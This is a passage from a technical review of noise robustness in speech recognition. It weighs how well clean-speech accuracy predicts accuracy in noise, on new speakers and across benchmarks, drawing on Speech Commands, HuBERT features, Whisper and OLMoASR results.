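Both sets of noise files were new to the clean-trained networks, so their errors of 13.2% and 15.0% show only that the second set is harder. After noisy training the errors are 4.8% and 5.5%, and the ratio between them is still about 0.87. Baranger and Maison take the lower error on the first set as confirmation that testing on the training noise overestimates robustness. Their caution is sound in general, but in this experiment it hardly mattered whether the networks had trained on those particular files. The F scores also differ by at most 0.01 between the two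 sets for a given training condition. The kind of noise mattered much more, since the average gain was 12 to 15 points larger in the training noise than in MUSAN noise.

The average network also seems to have changed differently from the best one. Training on both kinds of noise gave an F of 0.01 and an R of 0.65 on MUSAN. If the gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrowed while their sum barely changed, the average network lost accuracy on clean speech and gained about as much in MUSAN noise. The best network gained on both. The smallest networks may lack the capacity to learn both clean and noisy versions of 35 words, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

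### A tighter line, but is it flatter?

Training on noisy instead of clean speech raised the R² between clean accuracy and accuracy in the training noise from 0.71 to more than 0.87, and made the fitted lines much flatter. Baranger and Maison interpret the lower slope to mean that a small loss of accuracy on clean speech no longer brings a dramatic loss in noise. This is true of the percentages, but a line can flatten on ordinary axes simply because it moves up.

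Some of the reported flattening is probably due to the ceiling at 100% accuracy. Suppose the clean-trained and noise-trained networks each follow a probit line of slope 1 through their own best scores. At 90% clean accuracy, the clean-trained line gives 68% in noise and the noise-trained line gives 82%. Between there and the best scores, each additional point of clean accuracy corresponds on average to 2.6 more points in noise on the first line and 1.7 on the second. The slope on ordinary axes is therefore a third lower for the noise-trained networks, although the probit slopes are the same. Only a plot on probit axes would show whether any flattening remains.

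The rise in R² is harder to dismiss. A flatter line lowers R² if nothing else changes. For R² to rise from 0.71 to 0.87 while the slope halves, the typical scatter around the line would have to shrink to about 30% of its earlier size, provided the networks' clean accuracies were as spread out as before. If they were more spread out, the scatter would need to shrink less. With the slope and scatter both unchanged, a spread 1.65 times as wide would produce the whole increase. Noisy training could well widen the spread if it lowers the clean accuracy of weak networks more than that of strong ones.

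Chance is a third possible explanation, since there were only 40 networks. The 95% interval around 0.87 runs from about 0.77 to 0.93, which overlaps the interval of 0.52 to 0.84 for clean training. But 0.87 is the lower limit of what Baranger and Maison report for noisy training, so the relation probably is tighter after noisy training.

There is good reason to expect noisy training to change the relation. Unlike clean training, it penalises a network for relying on quiet details that noise wipes out, as classifier B did in the earlier example. It also changes which tests count as familiar. A test at 5 dB with the training noise is well inside the range of −5 to 25 dB that the networks trained on, and scores on two tests that both resemble the training data should be strongly correlated.

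If this explanation is right, the points should lie close to the line only where the noise is familiar. Baranger and Maison report the higher R² for noise from the training files, and they find the relation less pronounced for new speakers. The most informative addition would be an R² for MUSAN noise after noisy training, which would show whether the fit also tightens for noise that was not used in training.

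### Wrong labels are a different kind of noise

Baranger and Maison set out partly to test whether noise breaks the relation in speech, as Sanyal and colleagues had found for images. Training on noisy speech made the relation stronger. This doesn't refute the image result, which depends on wrong labels, because the noisy clips keep their correct labels.

The experiment also lacked other conditions behind the image result. The theorem requires the shift to leave the signal intact, but traffic noise covers the frequency bands that carry the word. Baranger and Maison also kept the version of each network with the lowest validation error, which would tend to discard a version that had begun to memorise mistakes. A fair test in speech would mislabel perhaps a fifth of the training clips, train until the network fits them all, and plot accuracy on clean speech against accuracy in noise.

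Acoustic noise can do similar damage if it differs from class to class. If the company had recorded "stop" only in moving cars and every other command in parked ones, engine noise would be a spurious clue for "stop". *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) studies this situation and proposes adding noise from another class to each recording, which weakens the link between noise and answer. The method made training robust to the false clue when it used the true noise signal, but in practice the noise has to be estimated from the stretches of a recording where nobody speaks. Baranger and Maison avoided linking noise to class by drawing noise at random for every clip.

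### Similar noise, other noise and a noise estimate

Spoken commands to a drone are an extreme case of speech in noise because the drone's microphone sits next to its rotors. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, trained small networks on ten commands from Speech Commands, plus classes for other words and for silence. They used rotor noise from one drone for training and from another for testing. The table shows results for one of their networks, which has 349,000 parameters, under five kinds of training. Noisy accuracy is the average over seven SNRs from −15 to 20 dB, and the last column is the share of clips with only rotor noise that the network mistook for a word.

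| Training noise | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
| General noise files from Speech Commands | 96.0% | 72.3% | 43.1% |
| The same, with a noise estimate as extra input | 96.3% | 78.1% | 30.3% |
| Rotors of another drone | 96.7% | 81.2% | 3.6% |
| The same, with a noise estimate as extra input | 96.7% | 83.1% | 4.9% |

The clean-trained network has the highest clean accuracy of the five and by far the lowest noisy accuracy, so choosing by clean accuracy would select the worst one for the drone. The line fits networks that share a training recipe, but clean accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between recipes.

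Training on noise from a similar machine improved accuracy by about nine points more than training on general noise, although the networks had not been trained on noise from the test drone. The networks could also be given a noise estimate, which is the older meaning of noise-aware training. The estimate is the level of each frequency band during the two seconds before the word. It added 5.8 points when the training noise was of the wrong kind and 1.9 when it was of the right kind. This makes sense because the estimate gives the network information about the current noise that its training data could not.

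Training on rotor noise did not make the networks robust to other sounds. In real recordings with alarms, traffic or footsteps near the drone, the version without a noise estimate gave 27 false alarms an hour, compared with about one an hour with rotor noise alone. When Lin and colleagues mixed varied sound events and overlapping words into the training clips, the rate fell to 15 an hour.

Variety also helps when the developer can't record the right noise in advance. *SimClass* (2025) presents a simulated dataset for transcribing classroom speech and compares several kinds of training noise by testing on real classroom recordings. A broad collection that included car and traffic noise did notably better than adult babble, though babble seems the more obvious choice for a classroom. The broad collection also matched noise simulated specially for classrooms. Baranger and Maison used only ten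 vehicle recordings and nine impulsive sounds across 90,000 training clips, and this lack of variety may partly explain why their gains shrank on MUSAN.

### Transcription in unseen noise

In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on full transcription. They further trained four sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, on about 60 hours each of Javanese and Sundanese. They trained one version of each model on clean speech and another on speech mixed with 24 classes of everyday sound. The noisy tests used eight other classes.

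Noisy training raised the WER on clean speech in all eight comparisons (four model sizes, two languages), usually by between half a point and five points. At low SNR it lowered the WER in six of the eight. The largest model's WER on Sundanese fell from 79.9% to 41.4% in heavy noise and rose from 3.7% to 4.1% on clean speech, which most users would accept. On Javanese the same model got worse in heavy noise, from 100.8% to 115.0%. A transcript with a WER above 100% is useless, so the Javanese results at low SNR reflect how many extra words a failing model inserts more than how well it recognizes speech.

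After clean training, these four models ranked the same on clean Sundanese as in heavy noise, except that the second and third swapped places. After noisy training, the two rankings were identical. In Javanese, noisy training made the rankings agree less, and the smallest model, by far the worst on clean speech, had the lowest WER in heavy noise. Four models can't establish a trend, but the Sundanese results fit Baranger and Maison's tighter line, and the Javanese results show that the ranking can break down when every model does very badly in the noise.

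### Adding echoes as well as noise

An older experiment at Facebook altered the training speech more mildly, and the downside was smaller. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained one large network on five public English datasets, including audiobooks, talks and telephone calls. They then trained it further on altered copies of the same speech. Each clip had a 40% chance of added noise, at an SNR between 0 and 40 dB, and a 20% chance of added reverberation, which imitates room echoes. If the two draws are independent, 48% of the clips were unaltered.

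The test of unfamiliar conditions was CHiME-6, a set of conversations recorded in homes with distant microphones. With no language model to correct the output, the further training lowered the WER there from 56.9% to 51.7%. The average WER on the public test sets rose slightly, from 6.6% to 6.8%. Because the two changes go in opposite directions, the network did not simply move up a line along which both accuracies improve together. Most of the increase came from telephone speech, where the WER rose by about half a point on each of two test sets, compared with no more than 0.2 points on any of the others. The average rise was small partly because Likhomanenko and colleagues chose the noise settings that did best on average across the validation sets.

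On public social media videos, which vary in speakers and topics as well as in noise, the gains from noise training were smaller. The WER fell from 16.0% to 15.6% on the clean videos, from 22.4% to 21.5% on the noisy ones and from 32.9% to 32.7% on the hardest. Training on just ten minutes of speech from the videos themselves helped more, lowering the WER on the hardest videos to 31.3% without the earlier noise training and 30.4% with it. After 100 hours, the WER was 26.8% with or without the noise training.

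The recipe differs from Baranger and Maison's in the share of clips altered, the loudness of the noise and the use of echoes, and any of these could explain why it did not bring a large loss on new speakers. The datasets were also far more varied to begin with. Training on more varied speech is a more direct way to improve accuracy on unfamiliar speakers. In *Candor-LR*, Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a recogniser on video-call conversations between people who were not in its training data. Trained without added noise on one collection of scripted speech, it had a WER of 26.6% using audio alone. Adding a second scripted collection lowered this to 22.7%, and lowered the WER on the first collection's own test set from 3.0% to 2.6%. Both error rates fell, as they would for a model moving up the line that relates accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, whereas training on noisy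 commands lowered the error in noise but raised it on new voices.

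## Do the input features change the relation?

The noise-trained networks that lost accuracy on new speakers all took a mel spectrogram as input. Baranger and Maison also trained recognisers on the raw recording, on a more compressed version of the spectrogram, and on the output of HuBERT, a large network already trained on audiobooks. HuBERT raised accuracy on average but nearly removed the correlation between clean and noisy accuracy.

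### What each input keeps

| Input | Numbers per one-second clip | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw waveform | 16,000 | Nothing |
| Mel spectrogram, 64 bands | about 6,400 | Phase, and detail within each band |
| MFCCs, 20 coefficients | about 2,000 | Also the rapid changes from one band to the next |
| HuBERT, base | about 38,000 | Not known exactly |
| HuBERT, large | about 51,000 | Not known exactly |

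To make the spectrogram, a program cuts the waveform into 25-millisecond windows, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at 201 frequencies in each. It drops the phase, which is the timing of each wave within the window. It then adds up the energy in 64 overlapping bands, which widen towards the high frequencies, and takes the logarithm of each total. Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) note in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* that these fixed bands work poorly when loudness varies widely and represent the pitch of children's voices poorly.

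Computing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) takes one more step, a cosine transform that expresses the 64 band energies as a sum of smooth waves. The program keeps the coefficients of the 20 slowest waves, which describe the broad outline of the spectrum. Each coefficient is a weighted sum over all 64 bands, so noise in a single band changes all 20.

HuBERT's features are learned. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained the network without transcripts, in three steps:

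1. Sort short frames of speech into 100 clusters by their MFCCs, so that each frame has a cluster number that roughly stands for its sound.
2. Turn the waveform into 50 vectors a second, blank out stretches of ten vectors, and train the network to predict the cluster numbers of the missing frames from the speech around them.
3. Sort the frames again, this time into 500 clusters based on the network's own internal vectors, and repeat the training.

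The base version of the network was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and the large version on 60,000 hours. Baranger and Maison kept the network's weights fixed and fed its vectors to their small recognisers. They used the base version and a large version that had been further trained to transcribe speech, taking vectors from the last layer and one earlier layer of each.

### Spectrograms, waveforms and MFCCs

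With clean training, spectrograms far outperformed raw waveforms and also beat MFCCs. This comparison used the five basic architectures, not all 40 networks.

The waveform contains everything the spectrogram does, so the recognisers must have failed to learn how to use it. Older work expected the opposite result, and *Speech Recognition Front End Without Information Loss* (2013) argued that an input that loses no information was a promising route to robustness against added noise. But a small network trained on 25 hours of speech has to learn frequency analysis from scratch. Zhang and colleagues' system instead passes the waveform through a layer of fixed filters, each tuned to one frequency, and then through filters that adjust to the sound. It reached 92.1% accuracy on the 35-word Speech Commands test, and 85.1% when they removed the fixed layer. They did not test it on shifted data.

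Spectrograms' advantage over MFCCs fits common practice. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025), a review, attributes the preference for spectrograms to the way they preserve patterns across time and frequency.

Baranger and Maison don't report a fitted line for each input, so their comparison can't show whether the input moves a recogniser along the line or off it. A transcription experiment comes closer. In *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, Shah and Raj trained the same network on audiobooks with nine different inputs. They measured the WER on clean speech and its average rise over a benchmark of noises and distortions. Adding the two gives the WER under shift:

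| Input | Clean WER | WER under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gammatone spectrogram (filters modelled on the ear) | 4.7% | 24.7% |
| Log spectrogram without bands | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Gammatone spectrogram with quiet sounds next to loud ones removed | 5.0% | 27.2% |
| Mel spectrogram | 5.3% | 29.0% |
| Difference of gammatones | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Power-normalised spectrum | 5.7% | 28.5% |
| Spectrogram without bands, with quiet sounds next to loud ones removed | 5.7% | 32.5% |
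| MFCCs | 8.3% | 42.2% |
| Power-normalised cepstral coefficients | 8.4% | 39.3% |

A straight line through these nine points has an R² of 0.94, though Shah and Raj don't compute a correlation. R² falls to 0.63 without the two cepstral inputs, which are much worse on both measures. Changing the input mostly moved this network along one line, with some departures from it. The difference of gammatones, which lowers a band's value when neighbouring frequencies are loud, matched the mel spectrogram on clean speech and was 2.7 points better under shift. That could be a real gain in robustness, but in a network eight times larger the two inputs were level under shift, at about 20%.

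### HuBERT as the input

On average, HuBERT features improved both accuracy and robustness. The exception was CNN14, the deep convolutional network, which did better with spectrograms than with HuBERT-base. Baranger and Maison don't say why. It may be because CNN14 detects local patterns, and neighbouring rows of a spectrogram represent neighbouring frequencies, whereas the 768 numbers in a HuBERT vector have no meaningful order.

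The large version beat the base version, while the choice of layer hardly mattered. Baranger and Maison attribute the large version's advantage to its capacity, but it also learned from about 60 times as much audio and from transcripts. The choice of layer may matter more in other uses of such features. In *Low-resource keyword spotting using contrastively trained transformer acoustic word embeddings* (2025), it made a clear difference, and the eighth layer of one model gave the best results overall. That test averaged the vectors over time and added no further network, whereas Baranger and Maison's recognisers could learn to make up for a less suitable layer.

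They then retrained all 40 networks on vectors from layer 21 of the large version, using speech mixed with both kinds of noise. The table compares the lowest error among these networks with the lowest among the noise-trained spectrogram networks. ρ is a rough estimate of effective robustness in percentage points, calculated as for the spectrogram networks in the previous section.

| Test set | Best error, spectrograms | Best error, HuBERT | F, HuBERT | R, HuBERT | Rough ρ, HuBERT |
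|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean held-out clips | 2.1% | 1.5% | | | |
| Noise from the training files | 4.8% | 5.3% | 0.32 | 5.72 | +3.4 |
| Noise from other files of the same kind | 5.5% | 6.3% | 0.33 | 4.67 | +3.7 |
| MUSAN noise | 6.1% | 6.8% | 0.24 | 2.83 | +1.4 |
| Texas Instruments digits | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.05 | 2.60 | +0.2 |
| Common Voice | 5.4% | 2.0% | 0.08 | 7.97 | −0.4 |

F and R are positive on every test, including the two sets of new speakers, where noisy training with spectrograms had given negative F scores. An error rate of 0.02% on the digits is about one misclassified clip.

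HuBERT does less well in the ρ column. In noise, the best HuBERT networks lie above the line for clean-trained spectrogram networks, but by less than the best noise-trained spectrogram networks did, because the HuBERT networks are more accurate on clean speech and slightly less accurate in noise. On Common Voice they lie almost exactly on the line, while the noise-trained spectrogram networks were 3.2 points below it. So on new speakers HuBERT removed the shortfall that came with noisy training, but added little robustness beyond what its clean accuracy predicts.

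Averaged over the 40 networks, F in the training noise is 0.32 with HuBERT and 0.16 with spectrograms, although the best spectrogram network does better there than the best HuBERT network. The weaker networks must therefore have gained the most from HuBERT. If the average network did not get worse on the digits, it gained at most five points on clean speech and at least 27 in the training noise.

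The scores still don't isolate HuBERT's contribution. The baseline appears to be the spectrogram networks trained on clean data, so F and R combine the effects of HuBERT and noisy training. Baranger and Maison don't report F or R for HuBERT with clean training.

### Why the correlation disappears

With HuBERT features, accuracy on the line "almost completely disappears", which Baranger and Maison attribute to all the models reaching similarly high scores. Models with such similar ID accuracy would give a low R² even if they followed a line closely. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in clean accuracy is only 11 clips in a test of 11,000, so the models' ranking may depend more on chance in training than on their design.

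This does not mean that ID accuracy has stopped mattering. If the HuBERT networks are alike in noise too, a developer loses little by ignoring clean accuracy and can take the smallest one. Testing whether a line still exists would require a wider range of accuracies, which could come from training the recognisers on a fiftieth of the clips. Plotting these networks together with the spectrogram networks would also show whether the HuBERT networks continue the same line or fall on a different one.

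Pretrained models can also be equally accurate on familiar data but differ widely on unfamiliar data, and then ID accuracy is a poor guide. In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) pretrained a network similar to HuBERT on every combination of audiobooks, TED talks and telephone calls. They fine-tuned each of the seven versions separately on ten hours of transcribed speech from each source, then tested the resulting 21 models on three collections that none of them had trained on.

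Two of the models were fine-tuned on transcribed telephone speech, and both had a WER of 10.8% on telephone speech. On Common Voice, the model pretrained only on telephone calls had a WER of 94.5%, while the model pretrained on all three sources had a WER of 30.9%. The likely reason is that telephone recordings contain nothing above 4 kHz, so the first model had never received the upper half of the spectrum. When the network pretrained only on telephone calls was instead fine-tuned on transcribed TED talks, which do contain those frequencies, its WER on Common Voice was 44.1%.

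The other two groups of seven models behaved much more like the image classifiers. For the models trained on TED transcripts, the published error rates on TED talks and on Common Voice fall near a straight line, with an R² of 0.92, or 0.75 without the model pretrained only on telephone calls. For those trained on audiobook transcripts, R² is also 0.92. Each group is small and all the models share one architecture, but this is among the best available evidence that pretrained speech models can show a linear relation.

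### Better features or more audio?

A recogniser that uses the large version of HuBERT draws on 60,000 hours of audiobooks (2,400 times the audio in Speech Commands), on transcripts, and on a network of about 317 million parameters, compared with 37 million for the largest of Baranger and Maison's own networks. Any of these could explain the gain on new speakers.

The pretraining audio is a strong candidate for the explanation. Volunteers read both the audiobooks and the sentences in Common Voice, so many voices, rooms and microphones may already have been familiar to HuBERT. In vision, too, pretraining on ImageNet lifted networks above the line on camera-trap photographs but not on satellite images.

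*Robust wav2vec 2.0* includes an experiment that changes only the source of the pretraining audio, with the same architecture and input throughout. Each model was pretrained on 450 hours of audio, then trained on ten hours of transcribed TED talks and tested on audiobooks. The word error rate was 23.1% after pretraining on TED talks alone, 15.7% on audiobooks alone, and 14.2% on a mix of one quarter TED talks and three quarters audiobooks.

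In *Noise-Robust Keyword Spotting through Self-supervised Pretraining*, Mørk, Bovbjerg and colleagues (2024) pretrained small command recognisers without any outside audio. They used 80% of the Speech Commands training clips without their labels, then trained the recognisers on the remaining 20% with labels. The pretraining method, Data2Vec, gives one network a clip with parts masked and trains it to match the internal values of a second network that receives the whole clip. The table shows their smallest recogniser, with 0.6 million parameters, in babble and café noise, which they used only for testing.

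| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 5 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clips only, clean | 83.2% | 54.8% |
| Clean pretraining, then clean labelled clips | 88.7% | 64.3% |
| Labelled clips only, half with noise | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| Clean pretraining, then labelled clips, half with noise | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| Pretraining to remove noise, then labelled clips, half with noise | 87.6% | 76.5% |

Mørk and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone makes the models more robust, and accuracy in noise rose by 9.5 points with clean data only. But a probit line of slope 1 through the first row predicts 64.4% in noise for a recogniser with 88.7% clean accuracy, almost exactly what the pretrained one reached. By this rough measure, pretraining moved the recogniser up the line, as more data of the same kind does in vision. Adding noise to the labelled clips moved it off the line, since accuracy at 5 dB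 rose while clean accuracy fell. Both pretrained versions are only about 1.5 points above the slope-1 line through the noise-trained recogniser in the third row.

The slope of 1 is an assumption, and the five models are versions of one small network. Even so, the result suggests that HuBERT's advantage on new speakers comes more from the outside audio it was trained on than from self-supervised training itself.

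The form of the input matters, at least for accuracy on familiar data. In *Toward a Universal Local Speech Feature Extractor Through Distillation*, Yang, Beramendi Caballero and colleagues (2026) compared a version of HuBERT that takes the waveform with one that had the same kind of pretraining but takes mel features. On keyword spotting, the waveform version scored 95.4% and the mel version 88.1%. In transcription of clean audiobooks, the mel version was slightly better, with a WER of 9.7% against 9.9%. Baranger and Maison, using only 25 hours of commands, found waveforms much worse than spectrograms. Large-scale pretraining apparently gives the network enough speech to learn its own frequency analysis and keep useful detail that mel bands blur. Yang and colleagues did not test either version on shifted data.

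Their work also addresses the amount of computation HuBERT needs, which Baranger and Maison call its obvious drawback. Replacing the layers that process the waveform with a two-layer network that needs 3% as much arithmetic left accuracy almost unchanged. It cut total running time by more than 20%, so most of the running time remains.

### Pretrained features in unfamiliar noise

Audiobooks contain little loud background noise, which may be why the best HuBERT network was no better in noise than the best spectrogram network. *Joint Learning using Mixture-of-Expert-Based Representation for Speech Enhancement and Robust Emotion Recognition* (2025) compared HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM for recognising emotion in speech, with all three classifiers trained only on clean recordings. At 5 dB SNR the macro F1 was 0.303 with HuBERT, 0.406 with wav2vec 2.0 and 0.506 with WavLM, and the order was the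 same at every SNR from −5 to 10 dB. WavLM may have done best because its pretraining included noisy and overlapping speech. Scores in noise alone can't show whether WavLM is more robust or just more accurate in general, and three models are too few to fit a line. WavLM would still be an obvious alternative to HuBERT for a recogniser in a car.

A study of language identification, the task of deciding which language a speaker is using, appears to contradict accuracy on the line. In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained speech network on clean recordings, recordings with babble, recordings with wind, or distorted recordings. They conclude that in-domain performance does not reliably predict robustness. For instance, the network trained on wind scored only 81.2% on wind but had the best average over all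 four tests, 87.3%. The network trained on clean speech scored 95.3% on clean speech and averaged 86.5%.

These ID accuracies come from different test sets, and wind is harder than clean speech. The line compares models on the same familiar test set. On the clean test, the networks trained on clean, distorted and babble recordings scored 95.3%, 94.8% and 90.3%. On wind, which none of the three had trained on, they ranked in the same order, with 73.6%, 70.8% and 61.1%. Derrida and colleagues also ran 80 training runs for each of three training algorithms to choose settings, but they report only the selected models. Plotting all the runs would give the first scatter plot of this kind for language identification.

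They repeated the study with a much larger system, pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of speech in 126 languages. After further training on clean recordings, it identified the language of 95.6% of clean test recordings from one read-speech collection. When the same recordings passed through LPC10, a codec that heavily compresses speech, accuracy fell to 61.8%. Training on babble raised it only to 68.1%, while training on speech that had passed through the codec raised it to 92.2%.

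## Does a low error rate on one speech benchmark predict low error elsewhere?

Developers of English transcription systems usually report word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and especially on its easier test set, test-clean. That number gives some indication of how systems trained on the same recordings will compare on phone calls or dinner conversation, but it is a poor guide for systems trained on different recordings. The evidence is patchier than for spoken commands, partly because word error rate is awkward to use as a plot axis.

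### Word error rate as an axis

A WER above 100% has no probit, and some published results are that high. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested six versions of Whisper on Mongolian recordings from Common Voice. All six had a WER above 100%, so they did worse than an empty transcript, which has a WER of exactly 100%. The smallest version had 123.0%, and one with six times as many parameters had 225.8%.

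The logarithm of the WER avoids this problem. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found an R² of 0.83 between the log of Whisper's WER in a language and the log of the hours of training audio in that language. The WER halved with every 16-fold increase in audio. But on a logarithmic axis, a fall from 200% to 100% counts as much as a fall from 4% to 2%, although the transcripts are useless at both of the higher rates.

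Another option is the share of sentences that a system transcribes without a mistake, which is a true accuracy. However, most systems would score near zero on any hard test, making them difficult to compare. LibriSpeech's test sentences average 19 words, so if errors fell independently, about 59% of sentences would be perfect at a WER of 2.7%, but fewer than one in 200 would be at a WER of 25%. Published comparisons mostly use plain WERs, and so do the fits below unless stated otherwise.

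Differences in transcription style also raise the WER. If the reference has "sixty-eight million dollars" and the system writes "$68 million", a plain comparison counts two errors in three words, although the system recognized everything correctly. A system learns the spelling and formatting conventions of the datasets it is trained on but not those of unfamiliar ones, so some of its errors on unfamiliar data come from style rather than misrecognized words.

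Radford and colleagues therefore standardise both texts before scoring. Their program expands contractions, deletes "um" and "uh", changes British to American spelling and writes numbers as digits. On several datasets it cut the WER by up to half. Because they developed it while inspecting Whisper's output, it might have favoured Whisper, so they compared it with another group's standardiser. The two had similar effects on most datasets, but on newspaper readings and two sets of telephone calls, their program lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than that of other models. Some of Whisper's lead on those three sets depends on the choice of standardiser.

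### One network, five training sets

Likhomanenko and colleagues trained separate copies of a 270-million-parameter network on each of five public datasets, and another copy on all five together. They tested every model on every dataset and on Facebook's in-house set of social media videos. The table gives WERs without a language model. The last column is the mean over the clean, noisy and hardest videos.

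| Training data | LibriSpeech test-clean | TED talks | Common Voice | Average of public test sets | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles read aloud (82 hours) | 32.7% | 42.1% | 78.0% | 50.4% | 73.2% |
| TED talks (452 hours) | 12.4% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 33.4% |
| Common Voice (693 hours) | 36.3% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| LibriSpeech (960 hours) | 2.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 17.4% | 38.8% |
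| Telephone calls (2,300 hours) | 14.4% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 20.6% | 35.8% |
| All five | 2.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 23.8% |

The network trained on LibriSpeech gets 2.7% of words wrong on the audiobook test set, test-clean, and 29.9% wrong on Common Voice. The network trained on all five datasets gets 2.5% wrong on test-clean, but it makes fewer than half as many errors on Common Voice, and its error rate on the videos is 15 points lower. The two networks' similar error rates on test-clean did not predict similar error rates on the other two test sets.

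Likhomanenko and colleagues conclude that no single public test set is enough to measure how well a model transfers. They also fitted regressions to predict a model's WER on the videos from its WER on one public test. The TED talks predicted it best, with an r² of 0.9, and Common Voice worst, with 0.2. When they put all the test sets into one regression, test-clean received zero weight, though that regression had only six data points.

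They recommend reporting results on several datasets, and say that the average over a large enough set is a good proxy for noisy, real-world speech. Across the table's six rows, the public average predicts the video WER well, with an R² of 0.84, but the TED talks (0.97) and test-clean (0.87) predict it better. Common Voice predicts it poorly (0.18). Two very weak networks, which get about seven words in ten wrong on the videos, dominate these fits. Without them, R² is 0.83 for the TED talks, 0.74 for the average and only 0.10 for test-clean. Four points are too few to prove much, but the average does much better than test-clean here. A developer could not have known beforehand that the TED talks would track the videos so closely, and using an average avoids the risk of relying on a poor predictor such as Common Voice.

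Every row of the table has the same architecture, so the table shows the effect of changing the training data. It can't show whether error rates on different benchmarks are linearly related across architectures trained on the same data, and Likhomanenko and colleagues ask for a larger study across models.

### Whisper against models trained on LibriSpeech

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, then tested it without using any benchmark's training data. They measured its effective robustness (its advantage over ordinary models with the same score on a reference test) with LibriSpeech as the reference. Their main example directly compares Whisper large-v2 with the large version of wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on LibriSpeech. Both have a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech test-clean, but on 13 other test sets wav2vec 2.0 averages 29.3%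 and Whisper averages 12.8%.

The gap is smallest on LibriSpeech's own harder test set, test-other, at 6.2% against 5.2%. On Common Voice it is 29.9% against 9.0%, and in meetings recorded by a distant microphone it is 67.6% against 36.4%. The smallest English-only Whisper makes about three times as many errors on test-clean as the best wav2vec 2.0 model, 5.6% against 1.8%, yet its average error rate over the 13 other sets is slightly lower, at 21.3% against 23.0%. Radford and colleagues report that supervised LibriSpeech models match or beat a person on LibriSpeech but make about twice as many errors as a person on other datasets.

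Radford and colleagues also added white noise and recorded pub noise to test-clean and compared Whisper with 14 other models, all of which had LibriSpeech in their training data. At an SNR of 40 dB, which is almost clean, many of these models beat Whisper. In pub noise below 10 dB, all 14 did worse than Whisper. One model, fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech, was second best with little noise but lost accuracy especially fast as the noise increased. The order of models at 40 dB therefore predicts their order at 5 dB poorly when Whisper is included. Radford and colleagues plot curves for the other 14 models but give no correlation to show whether those models kept their order among themselves.

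This comparison has the same weakness that Shi and colleagues found in vision, because test-clean is familiar data for wav2vec 2.0 but not for Whisper. Some of Whisper's effective robustness may therefore just be ordinary accuracy. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data.

### The baseline behind the claim

Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, built an open version of Whisper. They collected three million hours of English audio from the internet, filtered it down to one million, and trained models with Whisper's architecture on up to 680,000 hours of it. To measure robustness, they plotted the test-clean WER of 11 models trained on LibriSpeech against their average WER on five unfamiliar sets: Common Voice, CHiME-6 (the dinner conversations recorded in homes), CORAAL (interviews with speakers of African American English), and the headset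 and distant-microphone versions of a meeting collection.

They conclude that their models have positive effective and relative robustness, but report no fitted line, R² or ρ. They do report every model's WER on every set, so a line is easy to fit. The table shows a selection of these WERs.

| Model | Source of transcribed training speech | LibriSpeech test-clean | Average of the five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
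| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | LibriSpeech | 1.8% | 38.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | LibriSpeech | 2.7% | 47.2% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | LibriSpeech | 3.0% | 70.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 100 hours of LibriSpeech | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| NVIDIA Conformer-Transducer | Several datasets, including LibriSpeech | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| NVIDIA Conformer-CTC | Several datasets, including LibriSpeech | 2.1% | 21.4% |
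| Whisper tiny.en | Internet | 5.6% | 33.1% |
| Whisper large-v2 | Internet | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| OLMoASR large.en-v2 | Internet | 2.7% | 22.7% |

A straight line fitted to the 11 LibriSpeech-trained models has a slope of 5.5, so each extra point of error on test-clean goes with five or six more points on the unfamiliar sets. R² is only 0.36, and models typically fall about nine points from the line. Converting the error rates to logits, which is possible here because none exceeds 100%, raises R² to 0.44. The harder test-other set is a better predictor, with an R² of 0.62 without the logit conversion. It comes from the same collection as test-clean, so it is equally familiar to these models, but their error rates on it range more widely, from 3.5% to 13.4%, while ten of the 11 lie between 1.8% and 3.6% on test-clean.

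The scatter also has known causes. The models were trained on the same transcribed speech, but some had pretrained on far more unlabelled audio, one of them on a mix that went beyond audiobooks. The CRDNN, which learned from LibriSpeech alone, is 18 points worse than the line predicts.

Despite this scatter, Whisper and OLMoASR clearly do better than the line predicts. For a WER of 2.7% on test-clean, the line predicts about 50% on the five sets. Whisper large-v2's WER is 30 points lower than that and OLMoASR's is 28 points lower, roughly three times the typical prediction error. Different baseline models would change the exact figures but are unlikely to close a gap of that size. Of the two NVIDIA models, the one with the lower WER on test-clean has the higher WER elsewhere.

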